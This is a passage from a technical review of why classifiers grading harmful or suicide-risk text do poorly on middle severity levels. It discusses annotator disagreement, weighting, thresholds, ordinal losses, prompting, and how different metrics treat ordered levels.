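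Splitting the scale in this way can still improve a classifier's overall accuracy. Frank and Hall tested the method with decision trees on 29 datasets, none of them about harm, after dividing the values to be predicted into five ordered levels. The method was significantly more accurate than ordinary decision trees on 17 datasets and significantly less accurate on one. They measured overall accuracy, which doesn't show whether accuracy improved on the middle levels.

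### When people disagree about the label

The labels may also contribute to the difficulty. Krishnan and colleagues attribute part of the trouble with Ideation to posts about hopelessness, feeling like a burden or wishing not to exist. These posts fall between general distress and suicidal thinking, and trained professionals may grade them differently depending on circumstances that the text doesn't mention.

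The 20-post reliability check can't show how often this happens. The three psychiatrists had no practice posts and didn't discuss their grades afterwards. Krishnan and colleagues measured their agreement with quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), which corrects for chance and penalises each disagreement by the square of its distance in levels. Every disagreement was between adjacent levels, so the three pairs of psychiatrists scored high, between 0.938 and 0.957, where 1 is perfect agreement.

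Krishnan and colleagues warn that 20 posts leave wide uncertainty around each of these scores and could easily be too few to reveal a consistent disagreement about where Ideation ends and Behavior begins. They conclude only that clinicians who didn't write the definitions can understand them.

Claude Haiku 4.5 scored higher on the single sentences in their second test set (QWK 0.878) than on the forum posts (0.696). The clinician who wrote the sentences had made 45 of them deliberately impossible to grade, and the researchers removed these before testing, leaving 405. Clearer labels may partly explain the higher score, but the sentences were also short, and many of those at the lowest level didn't mention suicide.

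Disagreements between raters tend to be small in other studies too. In *Analyzing LLM Reasoning to Uncover Mental Health Stigma* (2026), two clinicians rated the severity of stigma in passages of language models' reasoning. They discussed any passage on which they differed by more than one point, and they never differed by as much as three. In *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), people rated the harmfulness of chatbot responses on a five-point scale, and most disagreements were again between adjacent levels.

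Annotators disagree about severity more often in some datasets than in others. *FigSIM* (2026) reports an agreement score of 0.65 for the severity of suicide-related memes. *Modeling subjectivity (by Mimicking Annotator Annotation) in toxic comment identification* (2023) cites a much lower Fleiss' kappa of 0.25 for tweets on a four-point toxicity scale. Neither figure shows which levels caused the disagreement.

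Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, do break disagreement down by level. They studied HateXplain, a collection of 20,148 posts that three crowdworkers each labelled as normal, offensive or hateful. These labels also describe different kinds of speech, but it is reasonable to treat offensive as the middle level. In the test data, the annotators split on:

| Majority label | Posts with a split | Share |
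|---|---|---|
| Normal | 278 of 782 | 35.5% |
| Offensive | 372 of 548 | 67.9% |
| Hateful | 300 of 594 | 50.5% |

The boundary model predicts a similar pattern if annotators' impressions of severity vary in the same way as the classifier's estimates. When each annotator has a probability p of crossing a boundary, three annotators split with probability 3p(1 − p). On average, they would split on a quarter of the cases in each end level and half of those in the middle level. The actual annotators split on offensive posts almost twice as often as on normal posts, close to the prediction, but only about 1.3 times as often as on hateful ones.

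Muhumuza and colleagues emphasise the boundary between offensive and hateful, which accounts for 42.6% of the disputed posts. In the other 57.4%, at least one annotator chose normal. Annotators evidently have trouble with the boundaries on both sides of the middle level, offensive.

### How disagreement limits the score

If annotators disagree about a text, no classifier can match all of them. When a test uses one randomly chosen annotator's label as the reference, the lowest possible error rate on a text is one minus the share of annotators who chose its most popular label (Inoshita, 2026, *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*). If 60% of annotators would choose medium, even the best possible classifier will disagree with the reference label 40% of the time.

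This limits F1 as well. Suppose a test set has 100 conversations of each of three kinds:

| Kind of conversation | Annotators choosing low | Choosing medium | Choosing high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly low | 90% | 10% | 0% |
| Probably medium | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| Clearly high | 0% | 10% | 90% |

The best possible classifier picks the level annotators chose most often for each conversation, and so assigns 100 conversations to medium. One randomly chosen annotator per conversation would label 10 + 60 + 10 = 80 of them medium, and 60 of those labels would match the classifier's. The highest expected F1 for medium is therefore about 2 × 60 / (100 + 80) = 0.67. For low and high it is about 0.86, which makes the highest macro-F1 about 0.79. A developer who saw 0.67 for medium might spend months trying to improve a classifier that was already as good as possible.

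A majority vote among three annotators helps only a little. It would label the "probably medium" conversations medium about 65% of the time, and another 14% of the time the annotators would choose three different levels.

A classifier can agree with annotators more often than they agree with each other, so agreement between two annotators is not the ceiling that researchers sometimes take it to be. In the example, two annotators would agree on only 44% of the "probably medium" conversations, while the best classifier matches either of them on 60%. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022) demonstrated this in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, using simulated annotators whose yes/no labels contained random noise. The annotators scored an average F1 of 0.58 against each other, while a simple model trained on their labels scored 0.67 against them. The model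 had learned the underlying pattern and applied it consistently, while each annotator's choices varied at random. Low agreement is still a useful warning, because it tended to go with lower model scores.

Low agreement can also limit how accurate the annotators are. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) proves that, under a mild assumption, their average accuracy can't exceed the square root of their average agreement. If pairs of annotators in a large group agree on 64% of cases on average, the average annotator is right at most 80% of the time. This result assumes that every case has a correct answer.

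Estimating the ceiling for real data is difficult because most texts have only a few annotators. Inoshita examined 10,753 texts that five people had each labelled as offensive or not. An existing public classifier had an error rate of 33.2%, and by his most cautious estimate at least 41% of those errors were unavoidable. Two other methods gave 62% and 64%. For emotion labels, the estimates ran from 38% to 103%, and a figure above 100% would mean the classifier made fewer errors than the best possible one. A developer who attributes poor performance on the middle level to the ceiling should therefore say how they estimated the ceiling.

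### Legitimate disagreement

Some researchers object to treating disagreement as noise. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) describes a growing body of work that rejects the idea that every text has one objectively correct label. On this view, two careful people can understand the same message equally well and still draw the line between medium and high in different places.

HateXplain offers some evidence for this, because its annotators also marked the words that led them to their labels. Muhumuza and colleagues looked at posts on which annotators disagreed about whether the content was offensive or hateful. In 58.2% of the pairs who chose different labels, the marked words overlapped by at least half, and some pairs marked exactly the same words. Carelessness is a poor explanation for that pattern. The overlap doesn't rule out misreading, though, since someone who misses a joke may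 still mark the same slur as everyone else. Muhumuza and colleagues acknowledge that with three annotators per post, a two-to-one split could come from one person's mistake.

In *ToxiREX* (2026), annotators of toxic comments explained their disagreements. Many were not real disagreements, because the annotators accepted both answers as correct or had made an error. Most of the rest were subjective, and the annotators usually recognised that the other person's answer rested on a valid reading of the comment.

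Legitimate differences between raters don't explain all of their disagreement. *A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements* (2023) also attributes disagreement about toxicity to problems with the comments, unclear instructions and true randomness. Inoshita estimates an average noise rate of 15% for the offensiveness labels and warns that treating every disagreement as unavoidable makes the ceiling on accuracy look lower than it is.

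The objection still matters when interpreting a low F1 at the middle level. If one psychiatrist grades a post as Ideation and another has good reasons to grade it as Behavior, a classifier that outputs Behavior hasn't failed in the same way as one that outputs Indicator. F1 counts both as errors if the first psychiatrist supplied the reference label. However, a service has to choose whose threshold to use, because each level on that scale leads to a different clinical response. The classifier's score then measures how well it follows that choice.

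### Telling the explanations apart

These explanations can all apply at once, but they predict different things:

| Explanation | What it lowers at the middle level | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Two boundaries | Recall and precision | Errors go to both neighbours, even when levels are equally common and nobody disputes the labels |
| Overflow | Precision | F1 recovers when levels are equally common |
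| Picking the most probable level | Mainly recall | The classifier assigns the level much less often than it occurs, and the median rule finds many of the missing cases |
| Unclear labels | Recall and precision | Annotators disagree more at this level, and its disadvantage shrinks on cases where they agree |

The boundary model and unclear labels could each explain why the prompted models in Zhang and colleagues' study found a smaller share of the moderate dialogues than of the severe ones. Overflow can't explain this difference because it doesn't affect recall.

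The most-probable-level rule can't explain the moderation service's trouble with Krishnan and colleagues' middle levels either, because the researchers assigned levels by cutting the service's scores at fixed points, not by comparing probabilities. In the simpler of their two versions, the cuts were at 0.10, 0.35 and 0.70, and F1 was 0.154 for Ideation and 0.229 for Behavior. The scores for the two levels overlapped so much that no cut could have separated them cleanly. The rule is a more plausible explanation of why the logistic regression never predicted Ideation, though the model had so few examples that it may not have learned to recognise the level at all. By contrast, GPT-3.5 put most posts in Lamichhane's Reddit data in the middle class, so a language model choosing from a list of names doesn't necessarily behave like an ordered probit model.

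HateXplain gives the best evidence that unclear labels are only part of the explanation. Muhumuza and colleagues trained BERT, a small language model, on the majority labels. It correctly classified 80.1% of the posts on which annotators agreed and 57.9% of those on which they disagreed. Among the disputed posts, it correctly classified 74.3% of the hateful ones and 45.4% of the offensive ones. Since all of these posts were disputed, whether annotators disagreed can't explain the difference between the two levels.

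A similar comparison could be made for suicide risk, because Krishnan and colleagues' corpus has only 54 Ideation posts. Two more psychiatrists could grade all of them, along with 54 posts from each of the other levels. If Claude Haiku 4.5 did about as well on the undisputed Ideation posts as on the undisputed Indicator posts, unclear labels would be the likely cause of its worse results on Ideation. If it still did much worse on Ideation, the developer would have reason to examine the classifier.

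## Can weighting, thresholds or clearer definitions repair the middle level?

A developer whose classifier does badly on a middle level can give that level more weight in training, move the thresholds between levels, or define the levels more clearly. These remedies address different causes, so seeing which one works helps show what was wrong. If extra weight fixes the problem, the classifier probably did badly because the level had few training examples, whereas the labels were probably unclear if better definitions fix it. Few studies of harmful conversation report scores for each level before and after such a change, so some of the best evidence comes from other fields.

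### Giving rare levels more weight

The training loss is the total of the penalties a classifier receives for examples it grades badly. A level with few examples adds little to this total, so the classifier can grade that level badly and still have a low loss. Class weighting multiplies each penalty by a factor, usually the inverse of the level's frequency, so that every level counts equally.

Inverse-frequency weighting can backfire when the level above the middle one is even rarer. Suppose 90% of conversations are low, 8% medium and 2% high, and one conversation has a 0.50 probability of being low, 0.35 of being medium and 0.15 of being high. An unweighted classifier grades it low. The weights in effect divide each probability by the level's frequency and rescale the results, which gives about 0.04, 0.35 and 0.60. The weighted classifier therefore grades it high, and medium comes second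 both times.

A study of speech impairment, a different domain from harmful conversation, shows how badly weighting can go wrong. Muller, Ortiz Barrañón and Roberts (2026), in *Per-Aetiology Contrastive Severity Embeddings with Phonological Pseudo-Labelling for Multilingual Dysarthric Speech*, graded recordings as healthy, mild, moderate or severe. For patients with ALS, a motor neurone disease, the final classifier had 1,501 mild training samples but only 207 moderate and 231 severe ones. Balanced weights made a moderate or severe sample count about seven times as much as a mild one. F1 for moderate fell from 0.589 to 0.038, and macro-F1 fell from 0.788 to 0.586. The classifier had pushed the moderate samples into severe, where recall was 1.00 but precision was only 0.32. (The unweighted F1 scores for the four levels average 0.763, not 0.788, so the exact drop in macro-F1 is uncertain.)

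Moderate had slightly fewer samples than severe and so received slightly more weight, so rarity alone can't explain why the weighted classifier favoured severe. Muller and colleagues attribute this to the weak separation between the two levels in the model's representation of speech. But the moderate level was still recognisable. A second method, which grades each recording by its 15 most similar training samples and uses no weights, did about as well as the unweighted classifier. The problem was how the weighted classifier drew its boundaries, although many of the study's labels came from an automatic method rather than clinicians.

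Weighting helps some classifiers. *UCSC-NLP at SemEval-2026 Task 13* (2026) describes a system that identifies who or what wrote a piece of computer code. Without weights, its macro-F1 was 0.086, slightly worse than always choosing the largest class. Weights raised it to 0.345, while accuracy fell from 0.884 to 0.787. One would expect this if the unweighted classifier had been failing to predict small classes that it could partly distinguish.

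A gain in one class can also come entirely at another's expense. In *Dimension-Specific Imbalance and an Adaptive Hybrid Label Strategy* (2026), a study of students' emotions in classroom video, a weighted classifier traded "one collapse for another", finding 62% of the confused cases but only 38% of the others.

Adding examples addresses a shortage more directly than weighting does. In *SuiChat-CN*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) graded excerpts from real Chinese Telegram group chats in six classes of suicide risk. They fine-tuned seven language models on labelled excerpts, which raised macro-F1 by 4.5 to 59.4 points over prompting alone. They don't report the fine-tuned models' scores for each level, so the middle levels may have gained more or less than the rest.

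Yang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Dual-Head Model for Suicide Risk Assessment via MentalRoBERTa*, tried weights first and then more data. Their model read five of a Reddit user's posts and predicted the risk level of the next one, on the scale from Indicator to Attempt. With inverse-frequency weights in part of its loss, its macro-F1 was only 0.354. The researchers then had a language model paraphrase posts from the rarest level, and added 3,722 new post sequences that several language models had labelled by vote. Macro-F1 rose to 0.510.

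The version trained on more data scored higher, but the researchers evaluated it by cross-validation on the enlarged dataset, so the test data had changed too. If a post and its paraphrase were in different folds, the model would also have trained on a near copy of a test case.

### Moving the cut points

Some classifiers produce a risk score and assign levels by cutting it at fixed points. Moving these points is easy and requires no retraining. This works well if the points were in the wrong place, but if the scores of neighbouring levels overlap, moving a point to catch more of one level misses more of another.

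The table shows this trade-off for Classifier A from the earlier examples. It gives the results on the same 2,000 conversations if the developer raises one of the boundary model's two cut points by half the width of a level.

| Cut points | Recall, low | Recall, medium | Recall, high | F1, medium | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.875 | 0.750 | 0.875 | 0.471 | 0.712 |
| Medium/high cut raised | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.500 | 0.514 | 0.703 |
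| Low/medium cut raised | 1.000 | 0.375 | 0.875 | 0.533 | 0.749 |

With a higher upper cut, the classifier no longer grades any medium conversations as high. It correctly grades 20 more medium conversations, but it now grades half of the 40 high conversations as medium. Macro-F1 falls by only 0.009, which hardly reflects 15 additional missed emergencies.

Raising the lower cut is worse for people at the medium level, because the classifier now misses 100 of the 160. Yet this version has the best macro-F1 and the best F1 for medium, because it sends fewer low conversations to the medium queue. A developer who searched for the cuts with the highest macro-F1 would therefore choose it over the other two, although it finds half as many of the people at the medium level.

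Developers also have to choose the cuts on data kept separate from the final test. Suppose a test set has eight severe conversations and the developer sets the cut just below the lowest of their scores, so that recall on the test is 100%. A new severe conversation from the same source is equally likely to take any of nine places in the ranking, so it has a one in nine chance of scoring below all eight. Expected recall on new conversations is therefore 89%, but the developer can't detect this drop using the same test set.

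*Multilingual Polarization Detection Using Transformer-Based Models with Class Weighting and Threshold Tuning* (2026) selects thresholds on separate validation data, which is the safer practice. For yes/no labels on polarising posts, the researchers tried thresholds from 0.10 to 0.90 and report macro-F1 gains of 0.87 to 5.98 points over the usual 0.50. They had also trained with class weights as high as 48, which would by themselves move the best threshold away from 0.50.

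Krishnan and colleagues chose thresholds for OpenAI's moderation service by eye from their test posts, which may have made the service look more accurate than it is. But they acknowledge that a systematic search could have found better thresholds. Their second version, which combined three of the service's scores and used new thresholds, raised F1 by only about 0.02 for Ideation and 0.05 for Behavior, and lowered it slightly for Attempt. These small gains suggest that overlapping scores are a bigger problem than badly placed thresholds.

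### Training on the order of the levels

An ordinary training loss depends only on the probability the classifier assigns to the correct level, so it penalizes grading a low conversation as high no more than grading it as medium. An ordinal loss accounts for the order of the levels. A common version, CORAL, turns a scale with K levels into K − 1 yes/no questions about whether the case is above a given level, and adds up the penalties. Grading a low conversation as high then counts as two wrong answers, while grading it as medium counts as one.

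All the questions share a single severity score s:

P(above level k) = σ(s + bₖ)

Here σ is a function that converts any number into a probability, and bₖ sets the position of the boundary. Because the score is shared and the boundaries stay in order, the answers can't contradict each other the way those from separately trained classifiers can. *Voice Biomarkers for Depression and Anxiety* (2026) uses this method to train a single score, which developers can later cut at different points for different decisions. A related method, CORN, applies each question only to cases that passed the previous one, then multiplies the probabilities.

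Neither method removes a middle level's second boundary. In the dementia study by Rauchmann and colleagues, an ordinal version of the model had a QWK (a measure of agreement that penalises distant errors most) of 0.549, compared with 0.477 for the standard version, but its F1 for the middle level was 0.023 lower. The study also gives conflicting figures for the standard model's average error, 0.340 levels in one place and 0.475 in another, so even the size of the general improvement is doubtful.

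*Differentiable Fuzzy Inference Layer* (2026) tested language models on reasoning about quantities, not harm, using eight ordered answers from "none" to "all". The larger of two CORAL models got 92.5% of the "none" cases and 83.7% of the "all" cases right, but only 10.9% of the "some" cases. The paper explains that one shared score can't make the fine distinctions needed in the middle. This explanation can't be true of every middle level, since the same model got 68.9% of the "few" cases right.

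Evidence on ordinal losses is more limited for suicide risk. Yang and colleagues combined CORAL with an ordinary classifier but didn't test the model without CORAL, so their results don't show whether it helped. The available results suggest that ordinal losses mainly reduce large errors, which supports the view that these are a separate problem from errors at the middle level's two boundaries.

### Grading in two stages

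Krishnan and colleagues suggest another way to classify Ideation more accurately, by first separating low-risk from high-risk posts and then choosing a level within each group. The second stage would be easier because it would only involve distinguishing Ideation from Indicator, or Behavior from Attempt.

The first boundary is a problem because it runs between Ideation and Behavior, the two middle levels. Suppose the first stage places 95% of posts from the end levels in the correct group but only 80% of those from the middle levels, and the second stage is right 85% of the time. The second stage can't correct the first stage's errors, so recall is 0.95 × 0.85 = 0.81 for the end levels and 0.80 × 0.85 = 0.68 for the middle ones.

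Existing graders don't provide an especially strong first stage for these posts. The moderation service had an F1 of 0.860 for identifying high-risk posts, and Claude Haiku 4.5 had 0.836. But 335 of the 516 posts were high-risk, so a program that labeled every post high-risk would score 0.787.

On other harm data, staged training looks more promising. In Yu and colleagues' study, the version of BRACE without its chain of intermediate predictions had the lowest macro-F1 for severity. *BingoGuard* (2025), which grades harmful chatbot responses on four levels, found that training a model to detect harm and grade severity together greatly improved the severity grades. Both results suggest that models benefit from learning related tasks, but they don't show that the middle levels benefited.

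Some services may not need a single grade. *Assessing Suicide Risk in Arabic Crisis Helpline Calls* (2026) splits a five-step scale into two yes/no tasks, one for wishes to be dead and general suicidal thoughts, and another for thoughts that involve a method, intent or plan. A call can be positive on both. This avoids forcing a call into one middle level, but someone still has to decide what response each combination warrants.

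### Changing the prompt

A developer can change a prompted model's grades by rewriting its instructions. Krishnan and colleagues tested three versions of their clinical prompt on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The standard version had a macro-F1 of 0.508. A version that drew attention to urgency and protective factors had 0.512, and a cautious version that told the model to choose the higher of two adjacent levels when unsure had 0.526. The 95% confidence intervals overlap heavily, at 0.467 to 0.544 for the standard prompt and 0.483 to 0.565 for the cautious one.

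Telling a model to grade higher is much like lowering its cut points. The small improvement is consistent with Gemini having graded somewhat too low. The cautious version had the best F1 of any prompted model for Ideation, but that score was still poor, so underestimating severity in general can explain only a small part of the problem.

Worked examples had a clearer effect, though not on macro-F1. The researchers set aside 64 posts as possible examples and tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on the other 452. As they added examples to the prompt, QWK rose from 0.698 to 0.769 and the average error fell from 0.529 to 0.440 levels. Accuracy rose from 0.597 to 0.648, or about 23 more correct posts, but macro-F1 rose only from 0.555 to 0.567. The extra correct grades were probably concentrated in the levels with more posts, and a level with fewer posts may have got worse. The examples seem to have helped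 the model learn the order of the scale, but not how to recognise every level.

Wang and colleagues found that three examples per class raised macro-F1 for 17 of 21 representative models on the Telegram chats. The examples lowered it for the other four, including Qwen3-32B, whose score dropped from 70.2% to 62.5%.

Asking for step-by-step reasoning was even less reliable. On the Reddit posts, it lowered Claude Haiku 4.5's macro-F1 from 0.562 to 0.435. On the short sentences written by a clinician, it raised macro-F1 from 0.671 to 0.685 but lowered QWK from 0.878 to 0.830.

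None of these experiments tests whether the clinical definitions helped. The best prompted model clearly beat the moderation service, but the two differ in training and purpose as well as instructions. To isolate the effect of the definitions, Krishnan and colleagues would have had to run the same language models with a prompt that named the scale without defining its levels. They acknowledge this and say it is the first experiment they would add.

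### Writing more detailed definitions

Berlin and Swanda held the models fixed while changing the definitions. They compared a one-paragraph definition of each type of harm with a much longer document containing decision rules, exceptions and worked examples. The harassment document was more than 300 lines long. The study used two yes/no labels, one for harmful intent and one for harmful content, so it doesn't test severity levels.

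The models disagreed much less often when given detailed definitions. On real ChatGPT conversations, GPT-5.4 Mini and Claude Opus 4.6 disagreed about harassing intent in 22.9 of every 1,000 cases with the one-paragraph definition and in 0.4 with the long document, a 57-fold reduction. Part of the reduction may reflect a narrower category, because two models that answer "no" to almost everything will nearly always agree. The long document excludes cases such as insults aimed at a chatbot, and as few as 16 sampled conversations still counted as harassment.

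People found the long rule documents harder to apply than language models did. On 392 conversations from a safety benchmark, three human annotators were not unanimous about non-violent crime in 30.1% of cases, compared with 8.4% for three language models. The annotators sometimes chose a related category or reacted to alarming words without working through the rules. For harassment, the rates were close, at 4.3% for the annotators and 3.8% for the models.

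Most of the sampled disagreements that remained between leading models were ambiguous cases in which each model relied on a different rule from the same document. So unclear definitions caused many of the original disagreements, but adding rules couldn't settle all of them. Agreement also doesn't guarantee accuracy, since models can share a mistaken reading.

Wang and colleagues come closer to a test on graded harm. Three psychology students labelled 300 excerpts while the researchers revised the guidelines over three rounds, and agreement (Fleiss' kappa) rose from 0.57 to 0.73. Practice may account for some of the increase. The researchers also discarded excerpts that annotators couldn't agree on, and left out the 36% of cases on which a panel of language models disagreed.

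With many disputed cases gone, accuracy still varied widely between levels. The table gives the range for six prompted models that had seen three examples per class:

| Class | Share of excerpts | Correctly graded |
|---|---|---|
| No risk | 35.3% | 72.7–92.0% |
| Depressive emotion | 6.4% | 42.2–79.9% |
| Ideation | 15.3% | 67.3–86.0% |
| Behavior or methods | 26.1% | 88.2–94.0% |
| Attempt | 5.9% | 44.8–81.8% |
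| Encouraging suicide or verbal aggression | 11.1% | 58.9–84.2% |

Every model did worst on either depressive emotion or Attempt. Five of the six did best on Behavior, a middle level, which suggests that having two boundaries is not enough to make a level hard. Talk of methods gives a model a concrete cue for Behavior, but to identify depressive emotion, the model must distinguish it from ordinary sadness below it and suicidal thoughts above it.

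A developer could therefore try defining a low-scoring middle level by something observable, such as an explicit statement or a named method. But the score would improve partly because the posts had become easier to classify. If the new definition moved posts about hopelessness from Ideation to the level below, F1 for Ideation might rise while the people who wrote those posts received less help.

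## Which measures take the order of the levels into account?

Macro-F1 ignores the order of the severity levels, because F1 doesn't reflect which wrong grade a conversation received. Classifier A graded five of the 40 high conversations as medium. If it had graded them as low, five people in an emergency would have got no attention. But macro-F1 would have risen from 0.712 to 0.713, because the medium level would have had five fewer false alarms.

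Several other measures penalise distant errors more, or at least take the order of the levels into account. The two classifiers from the earlier examples are useful for testing these measures because Classifier A sends many low conversations to the medium queue, while Classifier B grades 37 of the 40 high conversations as low. A third, Classifier C, grades every low and medium conversation correctly but never uses the high level, so it grades all 40 high conversations as medium. Its macro-F1 is 0.630.

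### Average distance

Mean absolute error (MAE) is the average distance between the predicted and true levels, with the levels numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. A perfect classifier has an MAE of zero. All 270 of Classifier A's mistakes are adjacent errors, so its MAE is 270 / 2,000 = 0.135.

Like accuracy, MAE gives every conversation equal weight, so it reveals little about performance on rare levels. A program that grades every conversation low is off by one level on 160 conversations and by two on 40, which gives an MAE of 0.120, better than Classifier A's. Baccianella, Esuli and Sebastiani report the same problem in *Evaluation Measures for Ordinal Regression*, with a model trained to predict hotel guests' ratings from one to five stars. For ratings of value, the model's MAE was 0.847, worse than the 0.756 obtained by giving every hotel the same rating.

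They propose calculating the MAE separately for each true level and then averaging the results. For Classifier A, this macro-averaged MAE is

(225/1,800 + 40/160 + 5/40) / 3 = 0.167

The program that grades everything low now scores 1.00. Classifier B scores 0.617, because its grades for high conversations are off by 1.85 levels on average.

The choice between macro-averaged and plain MAE can greatly change a system's rank. *SemEval-2017 Task 4* (Rosenthal, Farra and Nakov, 2017) made macro-averaged MAE the main measure for grading tweets on a five-point sentiment scale because only 308 of the 12,379 English test tweets were at the two ends. Sakai (2021), in *Evaluating Evaluation Measures for Ordinal Classification and Ordinal Quantification*, points out that a program that labelled every tweet neutral in the 2016 contest came tenth out of 12 on macro-averaged MAE and first on plain MAE.

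Macro-averaged MAE also stays at 0.167 for Classifier A whatever the mix of levels, because each level's average uses only the conversations that truly belong to that level. Like average recall, it therefore does not reflect how many false alarms reviewers will have to read. It also favours the middle of the scale. Baccianella and colleagues show that a program that must give every case the same grade scores best by choosing the middle level, so a developer who tunes a classifier on this measure may teach it to answer "medium" when in doubt.

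This measure is still an average, so a score of 0.333 could come from a classifier that is off by one level on a third of the conversations at each level, or from Classifier C, which is off by one level on every emergency. *An ordinal CNN approach for the assessment of neurological damage* (2021), a study of Parkinson's disease, recommends checking the MAE of each level and the highest of these. The highest MAE is 0.25 for Classifier A, at the medium level, and 1.00 for Classifier C, at the high level.

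### Predictions within one level

Adjacent accuracy, the share of predictions within one level of the reference label, is the easiest of these measures to explain and to score well on. Classifiers A and C both score 1.00. A program that always answers "medium" does too, because every level on a three-level scale is within one level of the middle.

A fourth level helps only somewhat. On Krishnan and colleagues' forum posts, random guessing puts 0.586 of predictions within one level, and answering Behavior every time would get 0.754. The best result in their study, 0.928, belongs to Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, whose macro-F1 was only 0.498. Their published accuracy, MAE and within-one share together determine how many of the 516 posts each grader got wrong, and by how much:

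| Grader | Correct | Off by 1 | Off by 2 | Off by 3 | Within one | QWK | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 305 | 153 | 50 | 8 | 0.888 | 0.696 | 0.562 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 255 | 224 | 32 | 5 | 0.928 | 0.684 | 0.498 |
| Moderation service | 255 | 186 | 60 | 15 | 0.855 | 0.604 | 0.395 |
| Logistic regression | 293 | 137 | 50 | 36 | 0.833 | 0.600 | 0.400 |

Llama made 21 fewer large errors than Claude but graded 50 fewer posts correctly. Whether that is better overall depends on the consequences of a one-level error. Confusing Ideation with Behavior can decide whether someone gets a scheduled follow-up or a prompt evaluation, and the within-one share counts that error as a success.

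The share also doesn't distinguish an error of two levels from one of three. The moderation service and the logistic regression have similar shares, 0.855 and 0.833, but the logistic regression confused Indicator with Attempt more than twice as often.

### Quadratic weighted kappa

QWK squares the distance of each error, then compares the total with what chance would produce. Classifier A's 270 errors are each one level off, so its observed total is 270.

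For the chance total, suppose the classifier had assigned the same number of conversations to each level but had picked them at random. The expected count in each cell of the confusion matrix is then the row total times the column total, divided by 2,000. For low conversations graded high, that is 1,800 × 55 / 2,000 = 49.5. The four cells that are one level off add up to

315 + 127.6 + 4.4 + 7 = 454

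and the two cells that are two levels off add up to 49.5 + 31.9 = 81.4. Those errors count four times, which makes the chance total 454 + 4 × 81.4 = 779.6, and

QWK = 1 − 270 / 779.6 = 0.654

A perfect classifier scores 1, and a grader that does no better than chance scores 0.

Even when distances are squared, many small errors on a common level can still outweigh larger errors on a rare one. Classifier B's 37 missed emergencies add 37 × 4 = 148 to its observed total, less than the 225 that Classifier A gets from low conversations graded as medium. Classifier B's QWK is 0.673, higher than Classifier A's.

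QWK also changes with the mix of levels, as *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) notes. If Classifier A's error rates stay fixed, QWK is 0.875 when the three levels are equally common, 0.654 in the running example, and 0.152 when 99% of conversations are low and 0.1% are high. When nearly all cases belong to one category, the score can become almost meaningless. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a study of summaries of court judgments, reports a QWK of −0.11 for two sets of ratings that were identical in 78.6% of cases and never more than one point apart.

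The chance total depends on the classifier's own predictions too. Adding up the squared errors in the table above gives 397 for Llama and 425 for Claude, so Llama did better before the correction for chance. Claude still has the slightly higher QWK, probably because its grades were more spread out, which raises the disagreement expected by chance. (The difference in QWK is well within the margin of error.)

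A classifier can miss a whole level with little effect on its QWK. The logistic regression never predicted Ideation, but its QWK of 0.600 is almost the same as the moderation service's and higher than that of GPT-4o-mini, which had a QWK of 0.571 and a macro-F1 of 0.489.

### Kendall's tau

Kendall's tau measures only whether the classifier puts conversations in the right order. It takes every possible pair of conversations. A pair is concordant if the classifier gives the more serious one a higher level, and discordant if it gives it a lower one. The usual version, tau-b, also allows for ties. In the form given in *Classification of Ordinal Data*, it is

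tau-b = (C − D) / √((C + D + T₁) × (C + D + T₂))

where C and D are the numbers of concordant and discordant pairs, T₁ counts pairs that share a true level but not a predicted one, and T₂ counts pairs that share a predicted level but not a true one. Classifier A has 300,875 concordant pairs and 4,600 discordant ones, and its tau-b is 0.600.

Classifier C scores 0.991 even though it recognises no emergencies. It never ranks a less serious conversation above a more serious one. Its only error is to tie the 40 high conversations with the 160 medium ones, and those 6,400 pairs are under 2% of all pairs with different true levels.

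On Zhang and colleagues' synthetic dialogues, the fine-tuned RoBERTa had the highest tau of the eight models but found none of the severe dialogues. Its tau was 0.656, well above the 0.5 that they treat as strong. They call its rankings "clinically misleading" and prefer GPT-4o-mini, which had a lower tau but found every severe case. They don't explain how the labels outside the scale, "not related" and "unsure", fit into the ranking, so the 0.656 may partly reflect RoBERTa's ability to identify dialogues unrelated to risk.

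A ranking can be useful to a team that reviews the most serious conversations first and stops when it runs out of time. It is not enough if the service acts on the level assigned to each conversation.

### Distance without equal steps

MAE and QWK both assume that the levels are evenly spaced, which is the assumption that Amigó and colleagues object to. They require three things of a measure for ordered levels:

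- **Ordinal invariance:** renumbering the levels without changing their order, say from 0, 1, 2 to 0, 1, 10, must not change the score.
- **Ordinal monotonicity:** moving a prediction closer to the true level must improve the score.
- **Imbalance:** an error on a case from a small level must cost more than a comparable error on a case from a large one.

By their analysis, the common measures each fail at least one:

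| Measure | Invariance | Monotonicity | Imbalance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy and within-one share | Yes | No | No |
| Macro-F1 | Yes | No | Yes |
| MAE | No | Yes | No |
| Macro-averaged MAE | No | Yes | Yes |
| Weighted kappa, including QWK | No | Depends on the weights | Depends on the weights |
| Kendall's tau-b | Yes | No | Yes |
| Closeness evaluation measure | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The last row is their own proposal, which meets all three requirements as long as every level occurs in the reference labels. It treats two levels as close if few cases lie between them. The measure adds up all the cases in the true level, all those in any level between the true and predicted levels, and half of those in the predicted level. The closeness is −log₂ p, where p is this total as a share of the data. For a correct prediction, the total is half of the cases in that level.

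In the running example, a high-severity conversation adds 6.64 to the classifier's total if the classifier grades it as high, since p is 20/2,000. It adds 4.06 if graded as medium, because p is (40 + 80)/2,000, and 0.86 if graded as low. The final score is the classifier's total divided by the total for perfect grading. For Classifier A, this is 2,732 / 3,082 = 0.886.

This avoids choosing the distances by hand, but the distances now depend on how common the levels are, which has little to do with danger. Medium and high conversations are both rare here, so the measure places them close together. Classifier C gets 61% credit for each emergency it grades as medium and scores 0.966 overall. Even Classifier B scores higher than Classifier A, at 0.931 compared with 0.886.

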